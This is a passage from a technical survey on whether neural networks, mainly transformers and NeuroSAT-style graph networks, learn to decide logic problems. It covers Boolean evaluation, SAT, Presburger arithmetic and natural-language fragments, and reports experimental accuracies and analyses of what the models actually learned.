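Additional passes also let the networks answer questions that required more steps than any in training. Too many passes made the answers worse, a problem known as overthinking.

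Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, show mathematically how this can happen. Their task is to decide which points of a graph are connected, a simpler relative of following implications in 2-SAT. They use a stripped-down transformer with a single attention layer and no feed-forward network, and give it a matrix P that spreads information from each point to its neighbours. Each pass triples the distance that information travels. After t passes, the network's state is

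E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) × (P^(3^t) − E),

where E is a matrix with all entries equal, as if every point were connected to every other. If γ were exactly 1, only the graph would matter. But after the number of passes used in training, information has usually not spread completely. Training reduces the resulting error by making γ slightly smaller than 1, which weakens the contribution of the graph.

This does little harm during training but grows quickly when the trained network runs more passes. If γ leaves 99% of the graph's contribution after three passes, it leaves about 75% after six and 8% after eight, and the network begins to report connections that don't exist. In one experiment, a network trained with three passes on chains of four points correctly handled chains of 16 points with six passes, but failed with fewer or more passes. Training with more passes widens the useful range.

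On SimpleLogic, looping helped modestly. A single layer applied eight times was about 7 points more accurate on LP problems than eight separate layers, and the advantage was about the same with up to 60 variables. The advantage disappeared when the layers had no feed-forward network.

### Evaluating a formula from the inside out

The 280-parameter network of Ito and colleagues is also looped, but it keeps working at any depth. Its input is a fully bracketed expression of zeros, ones and connectives, and its output is the expression's value. Each pass has five steps:

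1. Count the brackets from the left and from the right. The highest count marks the most deeply nested tokens.
2. Split these tokens into separate groups, one for each bracketed part.
3. Use attention within each group to add up its tokens at the position of the connective. The result is a tally, such as one 1, one 0 and one "or".
4. Use a small feed-forward network to turn the tally into a value.
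5. Replace the bracketed part with this value and leave everything else unchanged.

The table follows the expression ((1 ∨ 0) ∧ (¬(0 ∨ 0))), which has three levels of brackets.

| Pass | Expression before the pass | Deepest parts | Their values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ((1 ∨ 0) ∧ (¬(0 ∨ 0))) | (0 ∨ 0) | 0 |
| 2 | ((1 ∨ 0) ∧ (¬0)) | (1 ∨ 0), (¬0) | 1, 1 |
| 3 | (1 ∧ 1) | (1 ∧ 1) | 1 |

The network doesn't evaluate (1 ∨ 0) until the second pass because that part is not at the deepest level. After the third pass no brackets remain, so the network stops with the answer 1.

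Starting from random values and training only on expressions with one or two levels of brackets, the network found an exact solution in nine of ten runs. The resulting networks correctly evaluated every test expression at depths from 3 to 30, the longest of which had 7,441 tokens.

The feed-forward network only has to learn eight cases. "Not" can apply to 0 or 1, while "and" and "or" can each apply to two zeros, two ones or one of each. Expressions with a single pair of brackets already include all eight cases, and deeper expressions only repeat them in new places.

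Looping alone would not have been enough. Ito and colleagues trained ordinary looped transformers on the same bracketed expressions and ran them for the correct number of passes. The models scored at least 98% at depth 2 but only 50% to 61% at depth 3, where guessing gives 50%.

### Evaluation is much easier than satisfiability

Ito and colleagues' expressions contain no variables, so evaluating one means computing a value from known zeros and ones, which takes time roughly proportional to the expression's length. Deciding whether a formula with variables is satisfiable requires finding an assignment that makes it true or showing that none exists. For example, (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬p is satisfiable because it evaluates to 1 when p is 0 and q is 1.

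An evaluator can check whether an assignment satisfies a formula, but something else must supply the assignments, and 20 variables have more than a million possible assignments. So perfect evaluation at depth 30 is little evidence of whether a network could learn to search for a satisfying one.

### Networks wired like the formula

NeuroSAT, the message-passing network of Selsam and colleagues, searches for a satisfying assignment. It represents a formula as a graph with one node per literal and one per clause. It applies one learned update rule to every literal and another to every clause, so it can run on a formula of any size for as many rounds of messages as needed.

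Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT with 26 rounds of message passing on formulas with 10 to 40 variables, giving it only the answers "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". When tested on satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, it solved fewer than 10% in 26 rounds and 25% in four times as many. A formula with 200 variables has 2^160 times as many possible assignments as one with 40, so a method that worked only on formulas of the training size could hardly have done this.

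NeuroSAT also worked on formulas from other sources. Selsam and colleagues translated problems about small graphs, such as colouring their points, into SAT. After 512 rounds, NeuroSAT had found solutions to 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable problems.

But NeuroSAT can't prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. It starts by answering "unsatisfiable" with low confidence and switches to "satisfiable" with high confidence when it finds a solution. If it finds none, its confidence stays low however long it runs. It correctly classified 96% of unsatisfiable 40-variable formulas and 73% of satisfiable ones. Because it produces no proof of unsatisfiability, the 96% reflects only how rarely it reports a solution that doesn't exist.

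In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) combined this kind of network with newer methods for training long loops. Their network keeps a current answer and repeatedly revises it. During training, it gets feedback at several points, and only the last part of each run affects the parameters, which saves memory. It has 65,000 parameters, while the version of NeuroSAT they compared it with has 430,000.

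Both networks trained on formulas with 40 to 200 variables, then had to find solutions for larger ones without further training. All the test formulas were satisfiable. The table gives the percentage solved. "Paired" formulas come from Selsam and colleagues' generator.

| Network | Paired, 40–200 variables | Paired, 200–400 | 3-SAT, 40–200 | 3-SAT, 200–300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 37.3 | 5.2 | 41.6 | 11.3 |
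| New network, one run | 36.6 | 8.0 | 42.8 | 17.7 |
| New network, best of 64 runs | 55.8 | 26.7 | 63.2 | 44.8 |
| New network, with checking | 72.5 | 12.3 | 76.1 | 29.5 |

The best-of-64 result comes from running the network 64 times, with random noise added to each run, and keeping the answer the network scored highest. A single run is the fairest comparison with NeuroSAT, and it did about as well as NeuroSAT on formulas of the sizes used in training and around 1.5 times as well on larger ones.

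The version with checking sets some variables as it goes, tests every clause, and changes a value or starts again if a test fails. It never returns a wrong assignment, but it can run out of time before the network finds a correct one. It did best at the trained sizes but fell behind the best-of-64 method on larger formulas.

Even at the highest score, almost three quarters of the large paired formulas remain unsolved. Selsam and colleagues note that conventional solvers, by comparison, handle practical problems with millions of variables.

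A network may also stop too early. Salvatori and colleagues trained a similar network on mazes of 30 by 30 cells. With a large fixed number of steps, it solved 81% of 90 by 90 mazes and 47% of 120 by 120 mazes. When the network itself determined when to stop, it often stopped too early and did much worse.

### What came from training and what from the designer

Ito and colleagues' network generalizes mostly because of its design. The designers built in the counting of nested levels, the rule that the deepest brackets are evaluated first, and the stopping condition. From training, the network learned the eight cases, the attention pattern that gathers each part's tokens, and the fact that only brackets affect the count. The ordinary looped transformers also had to learn the order of evaluation, and they failed at one level of nesting beyond their training data.

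The design also limits the network. The network needs every bracket in place, because it relies on counting instead of inferring the structure. It also ignores the order of the two parts that a connective joins, which works for "and" and "or" but not for "if A, then B", whose truth value can change when A and B swap places.

The graph networks' designers supplied the connections between literals and clauses and gave the variables no names, so a new variable can't be unfamiliar. A graph network's success is therefore weak evidence about what a transformer would learn from formulas written as text.

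Training still matters when the structure is the same. Salvatori and colleagues compared their network with an older type of graph network on a puzzle about placing queens on a chessboard. Both used the same connections and trained on 10-by-10 boards. On 16-by-16 boards, theirs solved 63% of the puzzles in its best configuration, and the older one solved at most 26%.

NeuroSAT's search method also came from training, since the designers specified only how messages travel. Selsam and colleagues also trained the same architecture on different data, in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions. The network learned to recognise those contradictions instead, and classified new formulas of this kind with 100% accuracy. Selsam and colleagues found no evidence that it had learned a general method for proving unsatisfiability, and concluded that it had probably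 just memorized the three patterns.

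## What is known about Presburger arithmetic?

In Presburger arithmetic, variables stand for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Formulas combine equations and inequalities between sums using "and", "or", "not", "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃). A sentence is a formula whose quantifiers cover every variable, so it is either true or false. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that one algorithm can decide whether each of these sentences is true.

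Presburger arithmetic would be a demanding test for a transformer, but nobody appears to have published such a test. The available evidence comes from experiments on component tasks, such as adding, counting and testing divisibility.

### What the theory can and cannot express

The following sentence states that every number is even or odd:

∀y ∃x (y = x + x or y = x + x + 1)

Multiplying by a fixed number is just repeated addition, so 3x can stand for x + x + x. *Measuring the Complexity of Countable Presburger Models* (2026) gives, for any fixed n, a sentence expressing that every number leaves a remainder between 0 and n − 1 when divided by n.

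Presburger arithmetic cannot express the multiplication of two variables. A formula with one unquantified variable defines the set of numbers that make it true. According to a classical result in *A Dichotomy for k-automatic expansions of Presburger Arithmetic* (2025), the sets that Presburger formulas define are exactly the eventually periodic ones, which repeat at a fixed interval from some point on. The even numbers, for example, repeat every two steps. The gaps between the squares 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 keep growing, so no formula defines the squares. Setting x equal to y in a formula for x × y = z would define them, so no formula can express multiplication either.

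Presburger formulas with several free variables define exactly the semilinear sets. *Context-Free Commutative Grammars with Integer Counters and Resets* (Chistikov, Haase and Halfon, 2015) defines a linear set as all the points reached from one starting point by adding any number of copies of a few fixed steps. For example, the pairs (x, y) with y = x + x form a linear set that starts at (0, 0) and repeats the step (1, 2). A semilinear set is a finite union of linear sets.

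The decidability of Presburger arithmetic depends on its lack of multiplication. If multiplication is added, no algorithm can decide even the sentences whose only quantifier is "there is", which is the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem.

### Removing the quantifiers

Presburger's method, quantifier elimination, replaces a formula with an equivalent one that has no quantifiers. For example, it turns "there is an x with y = x + x" into "y is divisible by 2", which is true for the same values of y but no longer mentions x.

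*An efficient quantifier elimination procedure for Presburger arithmetic* (Haase, Krishna et al., 2024) explains that quantifier elimination needs an extra symbol for "divisible by m" for each fixed m. Without these symbols, a quantifier-free formula about y can only compare y with constants. Once y exceeds the largest constant, the formula is always true or always false, so it cannot express "y is even", which alternates between true and false forever.

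The sentence about even and odd numbers now reduces to "for all y, 2 divides y or 2 divides y + 1". Only the remainder of y when divided by 2 matters, so it is enough to check y = 0 and y = 1. Both satisfy the condition, so the sentence is true.

Inequalities take more work. "There is an x with y < 2x and 2x < z" asks for an even number strictly between y and z. The first even number above y is either y + 1 or y + 2, so the formula becomes

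(2 divides y + 1, and y + 1 < z) or (2 divides y + 2, and y + 2 < z).

With 1,000 in place of 2, the same approach produces 1,000 cases, even though 1,000 has only four digits. Each additional quantifier can multiply the number of cases again.

### Reading binary digits

A second method uses finite automata. *Algebraic Reasoning Meets Automata in Solving Linear Integer Arithmetic (Technical Report)* (2024) traces it to the logician Richard Büchi. The numbers are written in binary, one above another, and the automaton reads one column at a time, starting with the ones column. To check x + y = z, it only needs to keep track of the carry. The table shows 6 + 3 = 9.

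| Column | x | y | z | Carry in | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Twos | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Eights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The automaton rejects if any digit of z is wrong or if a carry remains at the end.

Each connective and quantifier corresponds to an operation on automata. "And" runs two automata side by side, which multiplies their numbers of states. "There is an x" erases the row for x and lets the automaton guess its digits. Applied to y = x + x, this gives an automaton that accepts exactly the numbers whose ones digit in binary is 0. "Not" swaps accepting and rejecting states, but this requires first removing the guessing, which can turn M states into 2^M.

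### What a decision costs

Haase and colleagues note that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time of Presburger's original procedure. Cooper's improved version, from the early 1970s, is triply exponential. In 1974, Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved a lower limit for every possible algorithm. For some constant c above zero, some sentences of length n take at least

2^(2^(cn))

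steps. When cn is only 10, that is 2^1024, a number with more than 300 digits.

Sentences that use only "there is" are much easier to decide. Chistikov and colleagues list this existential part as NP-complete. It is in NP because, if a solution exists, there is one with few enough digits to check quickly. It is at least as hard as SAT because it can express any SAT problem. If each variable must be 0 or 1, the clause "p or q or not-r" becomes p + q + (1 − r) ≥ 1, or p + q ≥ r. Adding a block of "for all" after the block of "there is" raises the complexity to nondeterministic exponential time.

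Haase and colleagues recently gave a procedure that removes one block of "there is" quantifiers in singly exponential time. Earlier procedures needed doubly exponential time, and the result refuted a published claim that nothing faster was possible. The new procedure works a little like trying y + 1 and y + 2 above. If a system of inequalities has a solution, at least one of exponentially many linear expressions in the remaining variables gives a solution.

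### No direct test

Searches in late 2026 for "Presburger", "linear integer arithmetic", "SMT" and "quantifier elimination" found no published experiment on training a transformer to decide quantified Presburger sentences. (SMT, or satisfiability modulo theories, extends SAT solving to arithmetic and other theories.) The searches could have missed a relevant study described only as work on integer programming or Diophantine equations.

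Two of the nearest results are quite far from a direct test. *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026) uses language models to guide a solver on 1,015 benchmark formulas about arrays, 400 of them in a logic that includes linear integer arithmetic. The models themselves do not learn to decide the formulas. *Toward Neural-Network-Guided Program Synthesis and Verification* (2021) trains a small feed-forward network to separate two groups of example points, then extracts linear inequalities from its weights. Such a network learns one definable set and can't decide sentences.

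### Recognising correct sums

Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, tested addition by having networks classify strings as correct or incorrect sums. For example, 110+01=10100 is correct because it means 3 + 2 = 5 in binary with the ones digit first. Half of the strings in each dataset are incorrect. Some of these are random, and others are correct strings with a few symbols changed.

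The networks have five layers and about 64,000 parameters. They were trained on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500, over 90% of which were longer than any in training. The table gives accuracy in percent, with LSTMs for comparison. "Average" covers ten training runs with the best of four training objectives. "Best" is the top score of 40 runs whose validation data included strings of up to 80 symbols.

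| Task | Transformer, average | Transformer, best | LSTM, average | LSTM, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (more ones than zeros) | 97 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Parity (an odd number of ones) | 56 | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| Binary addition | 64 | 88 | 74 | 92 |
| Binary multiplication | 70 | 92 | 78 | 92 |

The transformer's 88% on addition is weaker evidence than it looks. The LSTM's only mistakes were accepting correctly formatted strings with the wrong sum, which suggests a network can reach about 92% by checking the format and ignoring the arithmetic. Checking the format alone can reach the same accuracy on multiplication, which is beyond Presburger arithmetic. The transformer also made mistakes on correct sums and on strings with an extra plus or equals sign, so it had not fully learned the format either. In most cases, larger models did no better.

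The layout adds to the difficulty. The two-state automaton for addition reads the matching digits of all three numbers together. Here the numbers come one after another, so a network has to find the matching digits itself, and no finite automaton can recognise the correct strings.

*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports that a transformer trained only on synthetic data learned to count through carries and compare magnitudes, but added only approximately. Approximate sums are of little use for deciding equations.

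### Counting with polynomials, but not by twos

Majority and parity are both Presburger-definable properties of token counts. Majority is a linear inequality, and parity is divisibility by 2. Transformers learn majority easily but hardly learn parity at all.

Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) help to explain the difference in *The Counting Power of Transformers*. They study transformers with no information about position, and properties that depend only on how often each token occurs. In their idealised model, attention averages equally over the positions with the highest score. They prove that these transformers can express exactly the combinations of polynomial inequalities between counts. With a single attention layer, the transformers can express exactly the combinations of linear inequalities, which are the quantifier-free Presburger formulas without divisibility.

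With more layers, a transformer can multiply counts. Suppose a string has three a's, two b's, four c's and an end marker, ten positions in all, and the task is to decide whether the number of a's times the number of b's exceeds the number of c's. The first layer averages over all positions to compute the share of a's, 0.3. The feed-forward network keeps this value at the b's and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. The next layer averages again and gets 2 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.06, which is 3 × 2 divided by 10². Keeping the share of c's, 0.4, only at the end marker and averaging gives 0.4 / 10 = 0.04, which is 4 divided by 10². Since 0.06 is larger than 0.04, the answer is yes.

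These transformers still cannot recognise parity, however many layers they have. If a string contains only a's, any polynomial in the number of a's eventually stays positive, stays negative or is always zero. Any combination of such inequalities therefore gives the same answer for all sufficiently long strings, whereas parity changes with each added a. So these transformers can express some properties that Presburger arithmetic can't, but they can't express parity, which is one of the simplest properties it can. Transformers with positional information can recognise parity in principle, but training rarely finds a solution that works.

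Sälzer and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers, without positional information, to recognise strings in which the number of b's is at most the number of a's to the power k. They used 500,000 strings of up to 500 tokens for each k from 1 to 5. Accuracy was about 99% on new strings of these lengths and between 94% and 97% on strings of 501 to 1,000 tokens. They conclude that transformers can learn nonlinear counting properties efficiently.

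For large k, however, the longer strings hardly test this. With k = 5, four a's allow up to 4^5 = 1,024 b's, and three allow only 243. So on every string of 501 to 1,000 tokens, the right answer is "yes" exactly when there are at least four a's, which is a linear condition. The test with k = 2 is more demanding, because the number of a's required rises from 22 at length 500 to 32 at length 1,000. The model scored 94% on that test, its lowest result. This is good evidence that the model learned a useful approximation, but not that it learned an exact polynomial test.

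### A partial rule for common divisors

Divisibility also matters in *Learning the greatest common divisor* (Charton, 2023), where the rule the models learned is known in detail. Charton trained four-layer transformers to output the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers up to a million.

In base 10, the model got 84.7% of random pairs right. But on a test that covered the GCDs from 1 to 100 equally, it could produce only 13 of them: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. All are products of 2s and 5s, the prime factors of 10, so the last few digits of a number are enough to test whether any of them divides it. For almost every pair, the model output the largest number on its list that divides both inputs. For 60 and 90, whose GCD is 30, that number is 10.

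The high score comes from the distribution of GCDs. The share of random pairs with GCD k is about 6/(π²k²), so always answering 1 would be right 61% of the time. The 13 divisors on the list account for about 84% of pairs, nearly the model's whole score.

Which GCDs the model learns depends on the base used to write the numbers. In base 11, it learned only two GCDs up to 100, whereas in base 420, which has many small divisors, it learned 38. Increasing the model's size from under 300,000 parameters to 714 million raised accuracy in base 30 only from 93.3% to 93.4%.

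Some models later learned to recognise prime GCDs that do not divide the base. One model using base 1,000 stopped improving for about 100 rounds of training, then learned to recognise a GCD of 3 within a few rounds, and the number of GCDs it recognised grew from 13 to 22.

Changing the training data helped more. When small numbers were as common as large ones, the base-10 model learned 48 of the first 100 GCDs and its accuracy rose to 97.6%. When Charton also made large GCDs more common, the best model in any base learned 91 of the 100.

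The models learned a Presburger rule for a problem outside Presburger arithmetic. Testing divisibility by each number on a fixed list needs only the divisibility symbols that quantifier elimination adds. No Presburger formula can define the GCD, because such a formula could be used to express whether one variable divides another, which is impossible in Presburger arithmetic. Charton shows that transformers can learn several exact divisibility tests and combine them correctly, but a finite list can't cover every divisor.

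### From one formula to every sentence

In all these experiments the question stays fixed and the numbers change. For example, a network learns to recognise correct sums or to count a's and b's. A decision procedure for Presburger arithmetic receives a different formula each time and must interpret its quantifiers and connectives. Perfect addition would be a useful component of that procedure, but it would not enable a network to eliminate a quantifier or handle a "not" in front of a complicated formula. The same limitation applies to the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, which adds exactly but only for one modulus.

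Failure on the parts doesn't necessarily imply failure on Presburger arithmetic either. A network that can't tell whether a string has an even number of a's may easily decide "2 divides y" when y is in binary, since it only has to check the last digit. Most of these networks also had to answer in one pass, whereas quantifier elimination can proceed in written steps.

Butoi and colleagues point out that a transformer without a chain of thought runs in quadratic time, so it can't solve a problem that provably takes exponential time. Given the lower bound, the same argument rules out deciding all Presburger sentences in one pass, however good the training. With a chain of thought, some sentences would need a doubly exponential number of tokens. A trained network could therefore be practical only for part of the theory, such as short sentences or many of the existential ones.

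Testing such a part would be feasible, because existing solvers can label the sentences true or false. But the generator would need care, because the number of "there is" quantifiers would help predict the answer, much as the number of rules did in SimpleLogic. If a sentence starts with all its quantifiers, replacing a "for all" with "there is" never makes a true sentence false.

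## Do fragments with harder decision problems prove harder to learn?

Some Presburger sentences take doubly exponential time to decide, while forward chaining settles questions about definite clauses quickly. If transformers learn something like a decision procedure, they should do worse on problems that take longer to decide. The experiments described so far can't settle this, because they also differ in input format, network and amount of training data. The logician Ian Pratt-Hartmann and colleagues at the University of Manchester ran a more controlled comparison. They gave a model lists of English sentences and asked whether all the sentences in each list could be true together, varying only the grammar of the sentences.

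### From syllogisms to pronouns

Small additions to the grammar can make satisfiability much harder to decide. Every set of sentences in the table is contradictory, and each fragment's satisfiability problem is complete for the class shown. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and NEXPTIME is its nondeterministic counterpart.

| What the grammar allows | A contradictory set | Class |
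|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms with "non-" | Every artist is a beekeeper. No non-dentist is a beekeeper. Some artist is not a dentist. | NL |
| Verbs, but no "non-" | Some artist hates no beekeeper. Every beekeeper hates some artist. Every artist is a beekeeper. | NL |
| Relative clauses | Every artist who is a dentist is a spy. No dentist who is a spy is a hunter. Some artist who is a dentist is a hunter. | P |
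| Relative clauses with "not" | Every artist who is a dentist is a spy. Every artist who is not a dentist is a spy. Some artist who is a hunter is not a spy. | NP |
| Verbs and "non-" | Every artist admires every carpenter. Every artist admires every non-carpenter. Some artist does not admire every beekeeper. | EXPTIME |
| Verbs inside relative clauses | Every carpenter who admires some writer is an electrician. Every carpenter admires some writer. Some carpenter is not an electrician. | EXPTIME |
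| Pronouns | Some artist hates no beekeeper who admires him. Every beekeeper admires every artist. Every artist hates some beekeeper. | NEXPTIME |

"Every artist is a beekeeper" works like an implication, so finding a contradiction among syllogisms means following chains of implications, as in 2-SAT. A relative clause adds a second condition to the rule. Once that condition can contain "not", the sentences can express any three-literal clause, and the problem becomes as hard as 3-SAT. Verbs connect individuals. "Every carpenter admires some writer" requires a writer, another sentence may require that writer to admire someone, and so on. If the sentences can also use "non-", a decision procedure may have to consider every combination of nouns that might apply to an individual, and the number of combinations doubles with each noun.

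All seven contradictions in the table are easy to see, including the one in the fragment with the hardest decision problem, because a fragment's complexity class describes only how hard the worst cases become as problems grow.

### Five fragments in the wrong order

In *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022) tested the first five fragments. For each fragment they generated 60,000 training problems and 8,000 test problems, each containing 15 to 30 random sentences, and used the theorem prover Vampire to label them. They chose the number of nouns so that about half the problems were satisfiable, and used different nouns and verbs in training and testing. They then trained three pretrained transformers of that period to answer in one pass. The table gives percent accuracy.

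| Fragment | Class | Electra | RoBERTa | XLNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms with "non-" | NL | 82 | 86 | 61 | 76 |
| Verbs, but no "non-" | NL | 96 | 95 | 89 | 93 |
| Relative clauses | P | 95 | 96 | 92 | 94 |
| Relative clauses with "not" | NP | 91 | 91 | 60 | 80 |
| Verbs and "non-" | EXPTIME | 82 | 79 | 62 | 74 |

Accuracy does not follow complexity class in these fragments. The fragment with verbs and the syllogisms with "non-", which have no verbs, are both in NL, but their average accuracies are 93% and 76%. Adding "non-" to the fragment with verbs raises its class to EXPTIME and lowers its average to 74%, only two points below the syllogisms with "non-". Negated nouns therefore explain the drop better than complexity class does.

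Schlegel and colleagues' sampling method also made the EXPTIME problems easier than their complexity class suggests. About 80% of the sentences in these problems contain no verb, and in an estimated 90% of the unsatisfiable problems, those sentences alone are contradictory, so a model that ignored every sentence with a verb could still get most of the answers right.

### Learning the proofs instead of the logic

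A procedure that decides a fragment also decides every fragment it contains. The fragment with verbs and "non-" includes all the syllogistic sentences, yet after training RoBERTa scored 79% on it and only 70% on syllogisms alone.

Schlegel and colleagues then used the length of Vampire's proofs as a rough measure of difficulty. Depending on the fragment, between 29% and 86% of the contradictory problems had proofs of at most 12 lines. On relative clauses, models trained mostly on such easy contradictions recognised 99% of those with short proofs but only 70% of those with proofs of at least 42 lines. After training on contradictions with proofs of at least 22 lines, the models recognised 99% of the long ones but only 33% of the short ones. They also got 86% of the satisfiable problems right, so they were not answering "unsatisfiable" to everything. The models had probably learned what contradictions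 looked like in their training data. A correct search that gives up too soon could explain the first result, but it would not miss the easy cases in the second.

For another test, they built syllogistic problems around a chain of two to six implications that ends in a contradiction. Reversing one implication makes such a problem satisfiable but barely changes its wording. RoBERTa, the only one of the three models to learn this task, scored 96% when the test included longer chains, of up to ten implications. But it scored 54% on ordinary random syllogisms, no better than always giving the more common answer, even though the constructed problems covered every kind of contradiction that the fragment allows. Models trained on random syllogisms averaged 65% on the constructed problems.

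Longer lists of sentences were a weak test. Accuracy on relative clauses stayed at 94% when the lists grew beyond 30 sentences, but the average proof of a contradiction used only slightly more sentences, 3.58 compared with 3.50 in the shorter lists.

### A steady decline near the threshold

In a later study, Madusanka and colleagues found that fragments with harder decision problems were harder to learn, as complexity theory would suggest. They drew all their problems from near each fragment's threshold. For syllogisms, the threshold depends on the number of sentences per noun. When verbs are added, it also depends on the number of sentences per verb.

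The study used five fragments, each including the one before it. It trained T5-large, a pretrained transformer with about 700 million parameters, on 120,000 problems from each fragment, and trained another copy on all 600,000 problems. The solver Z3 supplied the labels.

| Fragment | Class | Average words per problem | Accuracy, trained on this fragment | Accuracy, trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
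| Syllogisms with "non-" | NL | 83 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| Adding relative clauses | NP | 129 | 80.7 | 85.0 |
| Adding verbs | EXPTIME | 97 | 79.5 | 83.7 |
| Adding verbs inside relative clauses | EXPTIME | 110 | 75.1 | 83.3 |
| Adding pronouns | NEXPTIME | 123 | 70.1 | 82.2 |

A second model, DeBERTa-v3-large, produced the same order of accuracy, with every score within 2.5 points of the first model's. Madusanka and colleagues conclude that computational complexity affects how well transformers learn, and suggest that text length also contributes. Length can't explain the whole order, because the problems with relative clauses are the longest on average yet have the second-highest accuracy.

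The sizes of the drops match the complexity classes less well. T5-large lost 1.2 points going from NP to EXPTIME, but 4.4 going from one EXPTIME fragment to the other. Training on all the fragments together reduced the gap between the fragments with the easiest and hardest decision problems from 18.2 points to 4.5. The training data contained the same number of problems with pronouns as before, so the improvement on them came from practice on the simpler fragments. Madusanka and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that contradictions in the complex fragments may depend mostly on the simple sentences. This also raises doubts about their data, because even problems near the threshold may then not be very hard.

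GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2, all since superseded, were also tested without being trained on the task. Only GPT-4 did clearly better than guessing, and the choice of fragment affected these models' performance much less than it affected that of the trained models.

### The same grammar with an easier question

In these five fragments, more complex grammar goes with higher computational complexity, so satisfiability alone can't separate their effects. *Identifying the limits of transformers when performing model-checking with natural language* (Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro, 2023) had already studied model checking, which can separate them. In this task, the transformer gets a description of a small situation and decides whether a given sentence is true in it. Suppose Hailee is the only actor, Alan and Tony are the only scholars, and Hailee loves them both. Then "Some actor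 loves every scholar" is true. Satisfiability requires searching for a situation that makes the sentences true, whereas in model checking the situation is given, and checking a sentence against it takes only polynomial time in all of these fragments.

The generator picks a sentence and an answer, then draws random situations until one gives the sentence that answer. If it drew the situation first, sentences with "every" and "no" would usually be false and those with "some" would usually be true, so a model could often answer correctly from those words alone. The situations contain at most four individuals, and each fragment has 500,000 training problems. The last column comes from a single model trained on 500,000 problems from all the fragments.

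| Fragment | T5-base | BERT | RoBERTa | T5-large, all fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 99.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Relative clauses | 95.0 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 99.3 |
| Verbs | 76.6 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 81.8 |
| Verbs inside relative clauses | 73.6 | 75.6 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Pronouns | 70.3 | 73.9 | 71.0 | 77.7 |

The fragments' order of difficulty is almost the same as for satisfiability, even though every fragment is now in P. For models trained on one fragment at a time, accuracy falls by 25 to 30 points from syllogisms to pronouns, compared with 18 in the satisfiability experiment. Adding relative clauses lowers these models' accuracy by 5 to 10 points. It lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 points in the satisfiability experiment, where it also raised the complexity class from NL to NP. Grammar alone could therefore have produced the steady decline in accuracy on satisfiability.

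The amount of computation may still matter. T5-large scored 95.6% on sentences with one quantifier and 80.8% on sentences with two, and the choice of quantifiers made little difference. Both tasks are in P, but with four individuals, "every artist is a beekeeper" takes at most four checks, while "every artist admires every beekeeper" can take 16.

T5-large was also less accurate when the situations contained more individuals than in training. With eight individuals instead of at most four, its accuracy fell from 99.8% to 76.1% on syllogisms and from 77.7% to 49.9%, which is chance, on pronouns. Adding nouns and verbs to the description lowered accuracy by less than four points in every fragment. Madusanka and colleagues suggest that the network uses attention to find the relevant part of the description but has not learned the checking procedure.

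### Forty points without changing the language

The choice of problems can matter more than the choice of fragment. Clark and colleagues' RuleTaker dataset uses a language that can express any 3-SAT problem, so satisfiability in that language is NP-complete. In *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, Richardson and Sabharwal (2021) ran Z3 on the dataset and counted how often the solver had to pick a value or backtrack from a contradiction. The median was zero for both, so simple propagation was enough to solve most of the problems.

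They then made harder problems in the same language by translating random formulas with five to seven variables, drawn from near the threshold. T5 and RoBERTa, trained on RuleTaker, scored 97.5% and 98.7% on RuleTaker's test set but only 57.7% and 59.6% on the new problems, where guessing gives 50%. The complexity class was the same, but accuracy fell by about 40 points, more than twice the largest gap between fragments in the satisfiability study by Madusanka and colleagues.

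Training on harder problems improved accuracy. Richardson and Sabharwal made puzzles from rules such as "If carrot and not steak then apples" and trained T5 in two ways on puzzles with ten variables. The table gives percent accuracy on puzzles with five to ten variables, where "easy" means far from the threshold.

| Training problems | Easy test problems | Hard test problems |
|---|---|---|
| From the whole range | 89.7 | 78.7 |
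| Near the threshold | 92.4 | 86.4 |

The best T5 model, trained on puzzles with 5 to 12 variables, scored 93.4% on new ones. At 30 variables, it got 84.9% of easy puzzles and 72.7% of hard ones right. At 50 variables, it got 59.1% and 51.8% right, respectively. Testing only on easy puzzles would have overstated how well the model generalizes to larger ones.

Another NP-complete fragment, syllogisms with numbers, makes it easier to see what such models rely on. Batawala Acharige (2025) studied it in *Reasoning with Natural Language*, a Manchester doctoral thesis. For example, "At most 25 doctors are artists", "At most 35 non-doctors are artists" and "At least 100 engineers are artists" contradict one another because the first two allow at most 60 artists. Solving each problem means deciding whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution in the natural numbers, so this is a narrow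 test of existential Presburger arithmetic.

Flan-T5-XL, a model with three billion parameters, scored 89.4% after training on numbers from 10 to 50. It scored 85.3% on numbers from 100 to 500 and 83.5% on numbers from 1,000 to 5,000, but only 78.6% on numbers from 100 to 5,000. Batawala Acharige suspects that the model compares first digits, which works when all the numbers have the same length but fails for 900 and 1,000. Replacing the professions with labels such as P_1 lowered accuracy to 73.9%, although names don't affect the logic.

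### Can a generator reach the hard problems?

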